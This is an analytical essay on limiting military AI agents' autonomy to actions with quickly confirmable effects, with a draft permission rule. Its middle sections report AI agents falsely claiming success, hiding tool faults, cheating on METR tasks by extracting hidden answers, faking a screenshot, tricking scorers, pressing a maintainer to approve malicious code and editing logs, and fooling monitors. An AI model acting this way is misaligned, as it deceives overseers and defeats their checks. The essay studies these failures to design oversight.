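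Buried targets rank last mainly because of what has happened in Iran. In mid-November 2026, 17 months after Israel and the United States first bombed Iran's nuclear sites, IAEA inspectors still had no access to the key ones, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. The agency's guidelines call for monthly checks of highly enriched uranium. Until inspectors return, the agency has to use commercial satellite images. According to Associated Press' *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify whether Iran has suspended* (2026), these showed regular vehicle traffic at the entrance to the Isfahan tunnels, where Iran stores such uranium, and activity at Natanz and Fordow whose purpose the agency could not confirm.

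In October, IAEA chief Rafael Grossi told the UN Security Council that the agency had identified no repair or reconstruction at any of the damaged facilities, according to NDTV's *Iran Has Not Reconstructed Bombed Nuclear Sites*. This is useful evidence about structures above ground but weak evidence about the underground halls. The agency knows even less about an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran declared on 12 June 2025. Inspectors were due to visit the next day, but the bombing began that day. *IAEA unable to verify Iran’s uranium stockpile after losing access to nuclear* (Weiss, 2026) reports that inspectors have never seen the plant and that its exact location is unconfirmed. The agency can't tell whether any bomb hit it.

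The cost column is the weakest part of the table. Satellite companies publish their prices, and anyone can estimate the cost of an interview, but nobody publishes figures for the harm done by offending an ally or losing an informant. Armed forces also rarely publish how long their own assessments take, so several of the table's delay figures come from commercial services or outsiders' investigations. A military with its own satellites may be able to confirm effects sooner than those figures suggest.

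The ranking also depends on comparing the most immediate effects, which are often not the ones a commander wants. A headquarters can confirm within seconds that it sent an order, but the purpose of the order is to make troops move. Exposed targets lose most of their advantage when the effect on the whole target system has to be assessed. War on the Rocks, an American site on defence policy, quotes the US Air Force as saying that such an assessment "typically requires weeks to months to accumulate the data". Surveying the audience of an influence operation takes about as long.

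The same article examines an 83 percent figure that the Pentagon claimed for the Iran campaign, based on the decline in Iranian drone launches. Doctrine calls such a measurement a battle damage indicator, which contributes to an assessment but can't replace one. The data supported the claim that launches had fallen, but didn't establish why. Iran could have lost its launchers, or its crews could have been saving drones or moving to new sites.

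### Differences inside a class

Two strikes can easily swap places in the ranking. Suppose one bomb is meant to disable the radar on a truck parked in the open, and it bursts in the air above the truck. The truck may look untouched and go silent whether or not the bomb ruined the radar, so headquarters could wait a week for good evidence. Another bomb is meant to keep missile launchers from leaving through a tunnel entrance before dawn, and it brings down rock over that entrance. A drone overhead can confirm minute by minute that no launchers are leaving that way, even if nobody knows the condition of the launchers inside.

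The buried target is then easier to assess than the exposed one. If the order had been to destroy the launchers, the same drone video would be nearly useless, and the strikes would rank as they do in the table.

Cyber actions can also reverse the table's order. If an agent knocks an enemy ministry's public website offline, anyone with a browser can see within a minute that the page no longer loads. The check should include a computer inside the country, because the ministry may have blocked only foreign visitors. The table ranks removing an intruder from one's own network as easier to confirm than an attack on an enemy's, but staff may need months to rule out another way in.

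Delays can vary more within a class than between classes. Viasat saw its modems drop offline over about 45 minutes, while outsiders had to wait about three months for the next published centrifuge count from Natanz, nearly 3,000 times as long. By comparison, a six-week survey takes only about 42 times as long as a one-day satellite order. These figures exaggerate the point, because extreme cases differ more than typical ones, and nobody has timed a representative sample of either class. Still, a headquarters that knows only that an agent plans "a cyber action" can't tell whether to expect an answer within an hour or in three months.

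A better unit of comparison is an action combined with a level of effect and a setting. For example, if a strike drops a span of a bridge on a clear day with a separately crewed drone overhead, a headquarters can confirm the physical damage in minutes. Confirming that fewer supplies cross the river as a result takes weeks. In thick cloud with no drone available, even the physical damage may stay unknown for days.

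Whether a strike's effects can be confirmed also depends on access to unusual sensors. Israeli intelligence had monitored hacked traffic cameras in Tehran for years before the 2026 war, according to a *Wall Street Journal* account relayed by The Decoder. After a strike, a force with only satellites would see a hole in a building's roof, but a force with such cameras might see that staff are still entering the building. The cameras would stop helping if the strike also cut their electricity.

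### When conditions get worse

Jamming most hinders confirmation in some of the classes that look easiest to confirm. If an enemy falsifies satellite navigation and blocks radio links, trucks report wrong positions and acknowledgements go missing. A headquarters may then find it easier to confirm a strike than the delivery of a message. A drone that has lost its link can still record the fallen bridge and bring the video back an hour later, but no recording at the sender's end can show whether a distant company received its orders. Jamming has little effect on scans of the force's own network over cable or on surveys that interviewers carry out on foot.

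Withholding satellite images changes the ranking mainly for outsiders. The US military has its own satellites and contracts with the main American companies, while journalists, aid organisations and some allies depend on what those companies sell. The restrictions continued after Planet reopened its archive in July. Abdel-Ghani's *US blocks satellite imagery to conceal the impact of its strikes* (2026), which relays a *New York Times* video, reports that by November they covered wide areas of the Gulf, Gaza and Lebanon, including places where US forces are not officially stationed. Euronews' *Washington kérésére műholdképeket tartanak vissza a közel-keleti háborúról* (2026) reported on 30 November that images were still being withheld.

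Abdel-Ghani mentions a tool built in 2023 that tracked destruction in Gaza by combining European Space Agency images with sharper American ones. Outside researchers left with only the European images may still see that buildings have fallen, but they struggle to identify the buildings or the weapons. For them, confirming a strike on an exposed object becomes much more like confirming a strike on a hidden one.

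Some of these outside checks reveal facts that a military would rather not publish. Raw Story's *New satellite analysis reveals massive damage US military sites suffered from airstrikes* (2026) reports a *Washington Post* count of at least 228 damaged or destroyed structures and pieces of equipment at 15 US bases, far more than the US government had acknowledged. The worry that Iran could use such images against American forces is reasonable, since images that let a newspaper confirm damage to a US base also let Iran assess it. But Victoria Samson of the Secure World Foundation, a nonprofit that studies space security, thought that restrictions on the images affected the American public's understanding more than the battlefield (Space.com, *'It probably will start a precedent'*).

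In bad weather, how long an effect lasts matters as much as how visible it is. Suppose a satellite passes once a day and cloud hides the target on 60 percent of passes. If cloud cover is independent from day to day, the first clear picture takes 2.5 passes on average, and there is about an 8 percent chance of no clear picture in five days. Cloudy days tend to come together, so long waits are more common than that. A fallen bridge span will probably still be in the river when the sky clears, but a runway may have been repaired by then, in which case the picture will show a working runway even though the strike succeeded. Cloud is less of a problem for ships, because radar satellites can find them through it.

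A shortage of analysts can widen the gap between easy and hard targets. In its account of the Iran campaign, The Decoder reports that human analysts can examine at most 4 percent of the intelligence material, so a person or a program has to choose what they see.

The order in which analysts assess strikes makes a large difference. In a hypothetical case, a force makes 480 strikes a day, half on exposed objects that take 20 minutes each to assess and half on hidden ones that take four hours each. Assessing them all would take 1,040 hours, but the analysts have only 200.

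| Order of work | Exposed strikes assessed | Hidden strikes assessed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| As the strikes arrive | 46 of 240 | 46 of 240 | 92 |
| Easiest first | 240 of 240 | 30 of 240 | 270 |

Working on the easiest cases first nearly triples the number of finished assessments, so a headquarters that counts finished assessments will prefer it. But it leaves 210 of the 240 hidden targets unexamined every day. An agent that uses these assessments to learn which strikes succeed would learn almost entirely from exposed targets.

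### Confirmable does not mean reversible

Some of the actions that are easiest to confirm are among the hardest to undo. A missile launched from the ground at a satellite is an extreme case. *Kinetic Physical Attack*, an entry by the Aerospace Corporation, a US research organisation that supports space programmes, describes such attacks as irreversible and says they give the attacker "near real-time confirmation of success". *Counterspace Weapons 101*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, also says that such attacks allow better confirmation, but this adds little support because the Aerospace Corporation's entry cites CSIS.

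This combination is common because breaking an object tends to make the change both visible and permanent. The generator's torn housing is easy to see and would be difficult to repair. It is much harder to see that the circuit breaker has been opened, and someone can easily close it again.

But how well a headquarters can confirm an action is not a reliable guide to whether it could undo a mistake. High-powered lasers and microwaves can physically damage a satellite without touching it, yet they often provide "little evidence of success to the attacker", according to the Aerospace Corporation. A strike on a buried plant can likewise do permanent damage that nobody outside can confirm. By contrast, a headquarters can change a setting on its own computers, scan them an hour later to confirm the change, and then reverse it. Jamming is also easy to stop, but its effects are hard to assess.

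Whether an action can be undone may also depend on timing or on the enemy. An agent that has altered an enemy database can restore the old entry only while it still has access, and restoring it won't bring back trucks that have already left for the wrong depots. In influence operations, deleting a post doesn't erase readers' memory of it. Most of the change in attitudes in the British experiments faded within months, but that would be too late for a resident who acted on a false message the same evening.

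An attack's effect on its target can also be confirmed quickly while its side effects take much longer to confirm. When a missile hits a satellite, the attacker learns of the hit almost at once. The debris spreads along the orbit, and more of it stays up after a high-altitude attack, where it may damage other spacecraft long after the strike.

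## The argument for limiting AI autonomy to confirmable actions

A headquarters can confirm some actions within seconds and others only after months, if ever. It could therefore let an AI agent act alone where confirmation is quick and require human approval everywhere else. The argument for this limit has four steps:

1. A commander cannot rely on an agent's own account of its work.
2. When someone finds an agent's error in time, people can correct it or stop it from causing more errors.
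3. Independent confirmation finds errors in time for some actions only.
4. Agents should therefore act without human approval only when they take those actions.

The conclusion also assumes that human approval makes unconfirmable actions safer. An officer who orders a strike on a tunnel doesn't learn what happened inside either, so defenders of the limit have to explain why it should apply to AI agents and not to officers.

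### False reports of success

An airline's AI agent tells a customer that a $686 refund has gone to her card, but the database contains no refund. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) counted cases like this in 9,876 recorded runs of simulated customer service by agents from eight model families. The agents failed in 1,730 runs, and in 616 of those their last message claimed success.

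Agents reported 45 percent of their failures as successes in airline tasks and 47 percent in retail, but only 3 percent in telecom, where the simulated customer could check the result independently. If the agents also reported all their real successes, about 12 percent of success claims in airline and retail tasks were false, compared with 0.4 percent in telecom. This suggests that independent checks may discourage false reports as well as expose them, but Advani cautions that one setting with such checks is not enough to establish the cause.

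Agents also hide problems that their tools have clearly reported. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (Guo, Liu et al., 2025) tested 11 models on 200 tasks with faults such as a broken file reader or a document that did not exist. When the file reader was broken, GPT-4.1 gave an answer without mentioning the problem in 27.5 percent of cases, and Kimi K2 did so in 97.5 percent. Some agents wrote a file themselves and presented it as the one they had been told to download. Changing the instructions reduced the deception only a little.

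*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos et al., 2026) reports tests in which agents running on 12 models reviewed sets of files. Nothing in the tests was broken, and each set was small enough for the model to process. The researchers used tool records to see which files the agents had opened, and counted a file as opened if the agent had seen even one line that appeared only there. Even so, agents missed at least one file in 774 of 1,140 runs. In 80 percent of those incomplete reviews, they either claimed to have read everything or did not disclose the gap. Agents that made false claims missed 58 percent of the defects planted in the files, compared with 32 percent for agents that had opened every file.

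Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDecept*, found much lower rates in everyday tasks such as returning a purchase or clearing an inbox. Three models appear in both studies:

| Model | Misleading reports in everyday tasks (Zhang and colleagues) | Misleading file reviews (Smyth and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0 of 472 | 36 of 100 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 62 of 414 | 56 of 100 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 114 of 459 | 34 of 40 |

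A perfect score on one kind of task is therefore weak evidence of honesty on another. The true rate may also be slightly above zero, because Zhang and colleagues used an AI model to judge the reports. Advani found that such judges tend to believe confident wording. Given one true and one false claim of success, the best judge would identify the false one about 65 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Zhang and colleagues gave their judge a detailed record of what each agent had done and took three votes per run, which probably made it more reliable.

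### Cheating on the task itself

An agent can also produce a result that looks right by breaking the rules. In June 2026, the testing group METR gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that the aim was to estimate the length of task the model completes half the time. METR (2026) detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. It defined cheating as exploiting bugs in the test or using methods the task did not allow. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

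METR's estimate depended on how it scored these runs. It was 11.3 hours under METR's standard method, which counts cheating as failure, 71 hours when METR left those runs out, and more than 270 hours when cheating counted as success. Someone who saw only the submitted work would have arrived at the highest figure, about 24 times the standard one. METR considered none of the three figures robust, and it believes the wording of instructions can affect how often a model cheats. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, but R&D World reports that OpenAI's own documentation also acknowledges that the model cheated on tasks and fabricated research results.

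AI agents sometimes cheat by faking the kind of evidence a commander would ask for. Secure AI Now's *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*, an advocacy group's account of METR's findings, describes an agent that faked a screenshot of a web application and offered it as proof that it had finished the work. According to the account, 16 percent of successful runs on the hardest tasks involved cheating.

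### From test tasks to a headquarters

None of these tests took place in a military headquarters, and several used tasks designed to bring out misreporting, so a commander can't use their percentages to estimate how often an agent would misreport a strike. The conditions in which agents misreported are more useful. For most models, Zhang and colleagues found the largest number of deceptive reports when a message claiming authority conflicted with the user's request. Broken tools and damaged files were another common setting for misreporting. A wartime headquarters will have both conditions, since orders can come from several superiors and the enemy jams radio links.

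Guo and colleagues found that strict output formats made deception more frequent, and military reports often have fixed fields. The file reviews also resemble checking a target list for outdated records, a long, dull task that is hard to verify without repeating it. If an agent read 700 of 1,000 records and claimed to have read them all, another school could stay on the list.

Test conditions that are unusual for most users may be normal in military work. When Britain's AI Security Institute tested seven models on a cybersecurity task, agents took 19 actions outside the intended scope in 10 of 122 runs, according to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*. An agent running Anthropic's Mythos 5 pressed a real software maintainer to approve malicious code, then edited its earlier activity to look harmless when challenged. OpenAI said the conditions did not reflect ordinary use. That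 is true for most customers, since the institute had allowed internet access and turned off the developers' cyber safety filters. But a military unit that attacks enemy networks would probably want the same settings.

Military agents could also do better than these results suggest. They might have fewer tools and be tested on the exact forms they will fill in, and newer models may be more honest. GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, misreported in only 1.7 percent of the judged runs in *AgentDecept*. But at that rate, an agent with 720 tasks a day would still file about 12 misleading reports, and the commander would not know which ones.

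Checking reports against the agent's own log would catch many false ones. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. METR says routine monitoring could have caught all of them, because no agent took effective steps to disable monitors or erase the evidence from its logs. METR picked many of the cases because they were interesting and relied heavily on what companies had published, so worse cases may have gone unreported.

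A log covers only what passes through the agent's tools, though. In the generator case, even an honest agent would know only that the aircraft had released the bomb. The first premise therefore holds for effects the agent can't observe, no matter how rare false reports become.

### When confirmation comes after the deaths

Finding an error early is most useful when someone can reverse it, as with a wrong setting on a force's own network. Early checks also help keep errors out of later decisions. Annett and Giordano warn that without continuous validation, risk "can compound rapidly and systemically" as commanders act on results that nobody has verified independently of the system.

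If a bomb hits an occupied house by mistake, a drone can confirm the error within a minute, but the people inside are already dead. Strikes on exposed targets are among the easier actions to confirm, so limiting autonomy to confirmable actions would leave AI agents free to take some of the actions that are hardest to remedy.

Supporters of the limit can reply that confirmation at least stops the agent from repeating the mistake. Suppose a fault in the mapping software shifts the coordinates of 40 generators by 60 metres. An agent strikes one every two minutes, and the first finding arrives after an hour. By then, about 30 bombs have landed in the wrong places. If the agent has to wait for the first finding, it drops one bomb, someone sees that the generator is intact, and the other 39 strikes wait until the coordinates are corrected. Waiting for that finding adds one hour in total, because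 the agent doesn't need to pause after every later strike to catch a fault that affects them all.

Waiting between strikes does not prevent unrelated errors. If 2 percent of the entries on a target list are wrong, each for its own reason, an agent that strikes 100 targets will hit about two wrong ones whether or not it pauses between strikes. A damage assessment also will not reveal that a target was wrongly listed, as the school at Minab was.

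So even on this reply, confirmation cannot justify the first strike. It limits how many people a faulty agent can kill, but gives no reason to let the agent risk killing anyone. Justifying that risk requires evidence about the target before the attack, and someone with the time and authority to reject that evidence.

A separate limit on irreversible actions would cover part of this gap. *The Controllability Trap* (Sahoo, 2026) proposes giving each military agent an "irreversibility budget". Each tool use gets an irreversibility score from 0 to 1, and the agent must stop for human authorisation when its total reaches the budget. If the agent misses a scheduled check-in with its operator, it may take only reversible actions until contact is restored.

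The budget would catch a long series of small steps that together commit a force to something it cannot undo. It is less suited to a single lethal strike, because no action can score more than 1. In Sahoo's example, each surveillance drone has a budget of 5. An armed drone with the same budget could make five strikes before it had to stop. A commander could set a lower budget, but that would require a judgement about lethal force that the formula cannot provide. The example is hypothetical, so there is no evidence yet of how well operators would choose the scores.

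### Satisfying the sensor

Even with a timely sensor, an agent can go wrong if its goal becomes the sensor's reading. Suppose headquarters wants a command post to lose power and judges the agent by a camera pointed at the post's windows. The agent could darken the windows by cutting power to the whole district, including a hospital. It could also attack at three in the morning, when the windows are usually dark whether or not the post has power. It could do either without access to the camera.

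In a human parallel, Ukraine's Army of Drones Bonus scheme awards military units points for confirmed hits, which they spend on drones and other equipment in an online government market. "The more you destroy, the more you receive," the head of Brave1, the agency that devised the scheme, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Each claim needs at least two supporting records. Ukraine counted 819,737 video-confirmed drone hits in 2025, according to Military Times' *Ukraine says more than 80% of enemy targets now destroyed by drones* (2026). The monthly total rose from about 105,800 in January 2026 to 257,264 in October, according to Averre's *Ukraine kept its battlefield receipts for allied cashback* (2026).

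Ukraine's government uses the points to change what units attack, and its Ministry of Defence calls the scheme "a direct incentive". According to an opinion article in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), a tank was worth eight points and a drone pilot 25. In December 2026 the government announced that short-range air defence units would earn five times the usual points for hitting jet-powered attack drones (Laichter, 2026, *Ukraine offers fivefold reward points to military units for downing jet drones*).

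None of these accounts describes a faked claim, and a unit that hunts drone pilots because they earn more points may be doing exactly what its commanders want. But the scheme can reward only what somebody has recorded. A crew that threatens a road so constantly that Russian trucks never set out may have done more good than one that films a hit on an empty truck, but it has less evidence to submit.

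The totals also count hits, and Averre notes that a hit may not destroy its target. Some of the rise in 2026 could come from more drones or better recording, so the rise doesn't show how much more damage Russia suffered. Brave1, which checks the videos, is independent of the units, but it also runs the scheme and so has a stake in its success. October's total comes to about 8,300 hits a day. If each hit took five minutes to check, the work would take 86 people working eight-hour shifts.

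Drone crews face an enemy trying to kill them, so they have a reason beyond points to want their strikes to work. An AI agent has no such stake, and in training its score may be the only thing that separates a good result from a bad one. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a summary of METR's August investigation, reports that OpenAI's agents worked for days on ways to trick their scorer into accepting cheats.

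Direct interference is probably the easier problem to prevent, because a headquarters can keep the agent away from the sensor. The headquarters should also monitor how the agent plans. METR's June progress report (2026) describes a researcher who stood in for an AI model and disabled or fooled existing monitors with modest effort. Monitors that could also read the researcher's notes would have caught the attempt almost immediately.

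To keep an agent from pursuing a sensor reading instead of the intended effect, headquarters can wait until after the action and then choose at random which of several signs of the effect to judge it by. For the command post, these could include its radio traffic as well as its windows. A team could also inspect one action in ten closely and look for harm that the order did not mention. The agent should not learn from the readings unless someone has compared them with what happened. These checks add cost and delay, so fewer actions will pass the test of quick and cheap confirmation than one would expect from a list of available sensors.

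A rule based only on confirmation would also give staff an incentive to choose destructive actions. If an agent may bomb an exposed generator immediately but must wait for approval to open a circuit breaker, staff in a hurry will be tempted to bomb the generator. Supporters can avoid this only by also considering how much harm an action could do and whether anyone could undo it.

### Drones that have lost contact

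Critics can argue that the limit allows autonomy only where it is least useful. A drone with a working radio link can send back video, so its result can be confirmed, but a human could also use the link to approve the attack. Once jamming cuts the link, neither is possible. The drone then has to act alone or fail, and the limit forbids it to act alone because its result can't be confirmed.

A force that loses its radio links to jamming can sometimes keep a person in control instead of giving the decision to software. Drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, which an enemy cannot jam, now make up 70 percent of the Ukrainian National Guard's drone fleet, up from about a fifth, according to *20% to 70%* (Vivdych, 2026). The cable lets the pilot keep flying the drone and headquarters keep receiving its video. However, one service's experience with short-range drones doesn't settle the question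 for a submarine or a missile flying hundreds of kilometres.

Losing contact with a drone also doesn't always prevent confirmation. A second aircraft may be able to watch the target, or the drone may bring its video back. In those cases a commander can allow the drone a few actions before contact returns and limit it to targets that people have already checked. If it finds something unexpected, it should return to base.

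The criticism is also incomplete, because a headquarters might want autonomy even when its links work perfectly. An agent that handles 720 supply requests a day saves a lot of staff time, even though an officer could approve any one of them. Still, the limit would force a military to give up some missions that are possible only with an autonomous system nobody could check, and this would hurt a losing force most.

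### Missile defence

A battery defending a city against a missile may have only seconds to fire. The missile may land before a person can approve the shot, and nobody can confirm the result of an interception before the decision to fire. Refusing autonomy can therefore also kill people, so human approval should not be assumed to be the safe option.

Whether automatic fire is safer depends on what else could be in the sky. Say that an incoming missile would kill 20 people on average and that an interceptor stops it 60 percent of the time, so firing at a real missile saves 12 lives. If the object is really a passenger jet with 200 people on board, and the interceptor brings it down 80 percent of the time, firing costs 160 lives on average. If p is the chance that the object is a missile, firing saves more lives than it costs when

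12p > 160(1 − p), or p > 93 percent

If the only other aircraft in the area are jets with a crew of two, the threshold falls to about 12 percent. The figures are invented, but they show why closing the airspace to passenger jets may do more to justify automatic fire than recording the result on camera.

The limit therefore needs an exception for missile defence. Whether that exception is justified depends on what the battery can identify before it fires and on tests against known objects. Between attacks, people can still confirm the results by comparing the radar records with the debris, then decide whether to let the battery fire autonomously in the next one. The exception should not cover a strike on a launcher that might fire tomorrow, even if a software developer calls it "defence", because a person has time to examine that target first.

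### Rivals who do not wait

Military competition may be the hardest objection to answer politically. If each action takes two minutes, and only one side's agents wait another ten minutes for a finding before acting again, the other side's agents act six times as often. A commander who expects to lose because of that difference has little reason to keep the rule, and one side's restraint does not make the other side's agents safer.

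But speed helps only if the steps work. For example, a plan might have five steps, each depending on the one before. In this example, each action succeeds 80 percent of the time, failures are independent, and checks are always correct.

| Method | Time | Chance that all five steps work |
|---|---|---|
| Act once on each step without checking | 10 minutes | 33% |
| Act three times on each step without checking | 30 minutes | 96% |
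| Check each action and repeat the failures | Up to 2 hours | 99% |

The side that checks needs at least an hour even when nothing goes wrong, so it cannot finish if the opportunity lasts half an hour. The objection holds in such cases. Repeating an action without checking whether it worked may be the best choice when the action uses few resources and repeating it does no harm, as with a message to one's own troops.

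Dropping three bombs at once, instead of checking after the first, uses three times as many weapons. It also gives no protection against failures with a common cause, because three bombs with the same wrong coordinates will all miss. A force that checks would find that fault after the first bomb and could still finish within two hours. How much the limit hinders a force therefore depends on how long the opportunity lasts, and the force can save time by checking only the steps on which later ones depend.

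Annett and Giordano warn that acting on incomplete data raises the risk of escalation. If two forces let their agents retaliate without confirmation, an accidental strike could lead to several rounds of attacks before either government learns how the fighting began. Neither side can remove this danger by acting faster, so each has an interest in the other's restraint as well as its own. That shared interest may be a basis for agreement, but it doesn't show that either side would keep to an agreement during a war.

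### Why agents and not officers

Supporters of the limit still have to give a reason to prefer a human decision when nobody can confirm the effect, and a human signature is a poor reason by itself. Witnesses told Congress in September that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). An officer who approves 40 strikes on tunnels in an hour probably knows no more about the tunnels than the agent that proposed them. Wong and Gerras found that US Army officers also send false reports, so the first premise applies to people as well.

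One reason to limit AI autonomy to actions whose effects can be confirmed is scale. A staff that issues ten orders a night can make at most ten undetected mistakes before morning, while a single AI agent could make hundreds. Copies of the same model also share the same blind spots, which tend to vary among officers. And an officer may notice something the order didn't mention, such as a child's bicycle outside a supposed barracks, and can be taken to court for ignoring it.

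These reasons support human decisions only if people have time to make them. An officer who must approve hundreds of proposals a night adds little judgement and ends up approving the agent's mistakes. Limiting the number of actions that nobody can confirm may therefore matter as much as requiring a person to approve each one.

### The argument that survives

After these objections, the case for a limit is narrower than the original one:

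1. An agent's report is not evidence of an effect that its tools did not observe, even if the agent is honest.
2. Confirmation can limit the damage from a repeated fault. It cannot undo an irreversible action or show that the order was right.
3. A sensor can do this only if its finding arrives before the next action that depends on it, and if the agent can neither alter the reading nor succeed by satisfying the sensor alone.
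4. An agent should therefore act without approval of each action only if someone can confirm the effect in this way and the harm from a first mistake would be tolerable. Elsewhere, people should decide, and the number of actions should be low enough for them to do so properly.

Missile defence remains an exception because waiting can be deadlier than a mistaken shot, but the battery has to pass tests before it is allowed to operate autonomously. Other exceptions would also have to be justified by the harm that waiting would cause and by what people had verified in advance.

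Under this version, an agent could send a box of batteries to a platoon without asking anyone, since a soldier can count them within minutes and a wrong box is usually easy to replace. It could not bomb a generator on its own, even with an excellent camera overhead, because the camera would show a mistake only after the bomb had fallen.

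## How such a limit could be written and enforced

An officer on duty couldn't apply that conclusion directly, because it sets no limit on harm or on how long a finding may take. A commander has to set both limits for each kind of task before the agent starts. One way is to issue a short written permission for each task and require the agent to ask before any action that no permission covers.

### A draft rule

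An AI agent may act without approval of each action only under a permission that a named commander has signed. The permission must state:

1. the effect that the action should cause, and whether this means a change in the part the agent touches, in that part's function or in the larger system
2. the sensor that will confirm the effect, which the agent can neither alter nor direct
3. the deadline, meaning the longest acceptable time from the action to a finding
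4. the cap, meaning how many effects may await confirmation at once
5. the fallback, meaning what the agent does if the finding is negative, and what it does if no finding arrives by the deadline

If any entry is missing, a person must approve every action. A person must also approve every action, however good the sensor, if a single mistake could kill someone or do other serious, irreversible harm. The only standing exception is a missile-defence battery that has passed tests against known objects.

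The cap should depend on how much the force could stand to lose if every unconfirmed action had failed, because one wrong map can make them all fail. A battalion that can spare three boxes of batteries should set the cap at three. If a finding takes 15 minutes on average, the agent can then make at most 12 deliveries an hour. To go faster, the battalion has to confirm deliveries sooner or risk more boxes. The cap must count effects, not commands, or an agent could send 40 drones with one command and have them count as a single action.

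The fallback needs separate instructions for a negative finding and for no finding. After a negative finding, trying again often makes sense. If no finding arrives, the first attempt may have worked, so the agent should usually stop and tell a person. The software that relays the agent's commands should keep the count where the agent can't write to it, and refuse further commands once the count reaches the cap.

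Pentagon guidance that took effect on 8 September 2026 already treats AI-generated code as "unverified input" and requires a person to approve AI-generated changes to functions critical to security or safety, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. A reviewer can read code before anyone runs it but can confirm a military action's effect only afterward, so the draft rule needs a deadline and a cap as well as a reviewer.

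### Six tasks

The table applies the draft rule to six tasks. The deadlines and caps are invented, and a commander would have to set real ones for the situation. "With approval" means a person approves each action before the agent carries it out. "Only advise" means the agent may draft and recommend, but a person takes the action.

| Task | Effect to confirm | Sensor | Deadline | Cap | If no finding arrives | The agent may |
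|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resupply by drone | The platoon has the right item | Soldier who counts the contents | 20 minutes after landing | 3 boxes | An officer calls the platoon | Act alone |
| Change a radio frequency | Every station can talk on the new one | Separate receiver, operators' roll call | 3 minutes | 1 change | Headquarters calls on the old frequency | Act alone, within an approved list |
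| Isolate a computer on its own network | No traffic in or out, other services still work | Traffic monitor run by another team | 1 minute | 5 computers | Stop and alert an administrator | Act alone on ordinary machines |
| Strike a vehicle | The vehicle can't move or fire | Separately crewed drone | Before any second shot | 1 strike | Hold fire | Act with approval |
| Run online personas | Readers change what they do | Separate survey team | Weeks to months | None that would work | Staff stop posting | Only advise |
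| Order an allied battery to fire | Shells hit the intended target | Separately crewed drone, liaison officer | Before the next salvo | 1 salvo | An officer calls the battery | Only advise |

The resupply permission should cover batteries and bandages but not scarce missiles. It should also exclude flights over crowded roads, where a crash could kill someone.

A station that misses the announcement of a frequency change stays on the old frequency and can't hear calls on the new one. Headquarters should therefore keep a receiver on each frequency until every station has answered. The Pentagon is supporting Project Spectrum Strike, AI software that coordinates and authorises the US government's use of radio frequencies, according to The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*. The software's authorisation would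 show that a unit may use a frequency, but not that the unit's radios can receive one another's signals on it.

Isolating a computer is easy to reverse, but the computer may run something that other people need, such as an air-defence link. The agent should need an administrator's approval to isolate such a machine. It should also not be able to isolate the computers that monitor it.

Before approving a shot at the vehicle, the officer needs evidence about it that doesn't come from the target record. The drone's finding helps only with the decision to fire again, which needs a new approval because rescuers may have arrived.

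Online personas do not qualify for autonomous operation because survey results on their effect arrive long after the posts. An officer could approve each post, but would know no more about its effect than the agent does. It would be better for staff to publish a few messages themselves and test them, while the agent drafts the messages and helps plan the survey.

An agent's order to an allied battery would pass several of the tests, since a drone can film where the shells land. But the shells can kill people, and the allied commander may need a government's permission. An officer should ask about that permission directly. In missile defence, the agent can still send radar data to the battery and leave the decision to fire to the rules that the battery's country has set.

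Annett and Giordano call the commercial model, in which autonomous agents are the "primary drivers", "fundamentally inappropriate" for military command. They want people to keep judgement and responsibility on matters of consequence. The draft rule is compatible with that if decisions about a box of batteries don't count as consequential. They might object to the frequency change, though, because losing contact can cause a unit to lose a battle.

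### What existing rules regulate

None of the main existing rules and proposals makes autonomy depend on confirmed effects, though a US presidential memorandum comes close.

| Rule or proposal | State in early December 2026 | What it regulates | Does it ask for confirmed effects? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Directive 3000.09 on autonomy in weapons | In force, update overdue | Human judgement over the use of force | No |
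| US memorandum NSPM-11 on AI in national security | In force since June | Whether AI systems are reliable and controllable | Partly: it asks for monitoring of outcomes |
| Red Cross proposal | Not adopted | Predictability and type of target | No |
| UN talks on autonomous weapons | Two years of drafting ahead | Nothing yet | No agreed text |
| The Pentagon's terms for Anthropic | In dispute | Use: anything lawful | No |
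| Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon | In dispute | Use: two exceptions | No |

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), known as Directive 3000.09, revised a 2012 policy. According to *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023), commanders must use autonomous weapons with appropriate care and follow the law of war, safety rules and rules of engagement. Breaking Defense reported that the revision added a flowchart of go/no-go decisions and a working group but no major new limits. The revision does not prohibit any particular weapon.

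The directive aims to prevent failures that lead to an "unintended engagement". The 2012 text defined this as force that harms people or damages objects the operators did not intend to target, according to FAS, an American science-policy group. A commander can recognise an unintended engagement only by finding out what the weapon hit, but the directive doesn't make permission to fire again depend on finding out. It is also debatable whether the definition covers a school that operators hit on purpose because they believed it was a naval building.

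The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days from 5 June to update the directive. The deadline passed on 3 September, and by early December there was no public sign of a new version. The memorandum also requires AI systems for national security to be controllable, which it defines as the ability to "monitor the operation and outcomes of a system" and correct it. But it doesn't specify what counts as an outcome, who should monitor it or how soon. A contractor could argue that a log of weapon releases is enough. The updated directive could rule this out by requiring evidence from outside the system.

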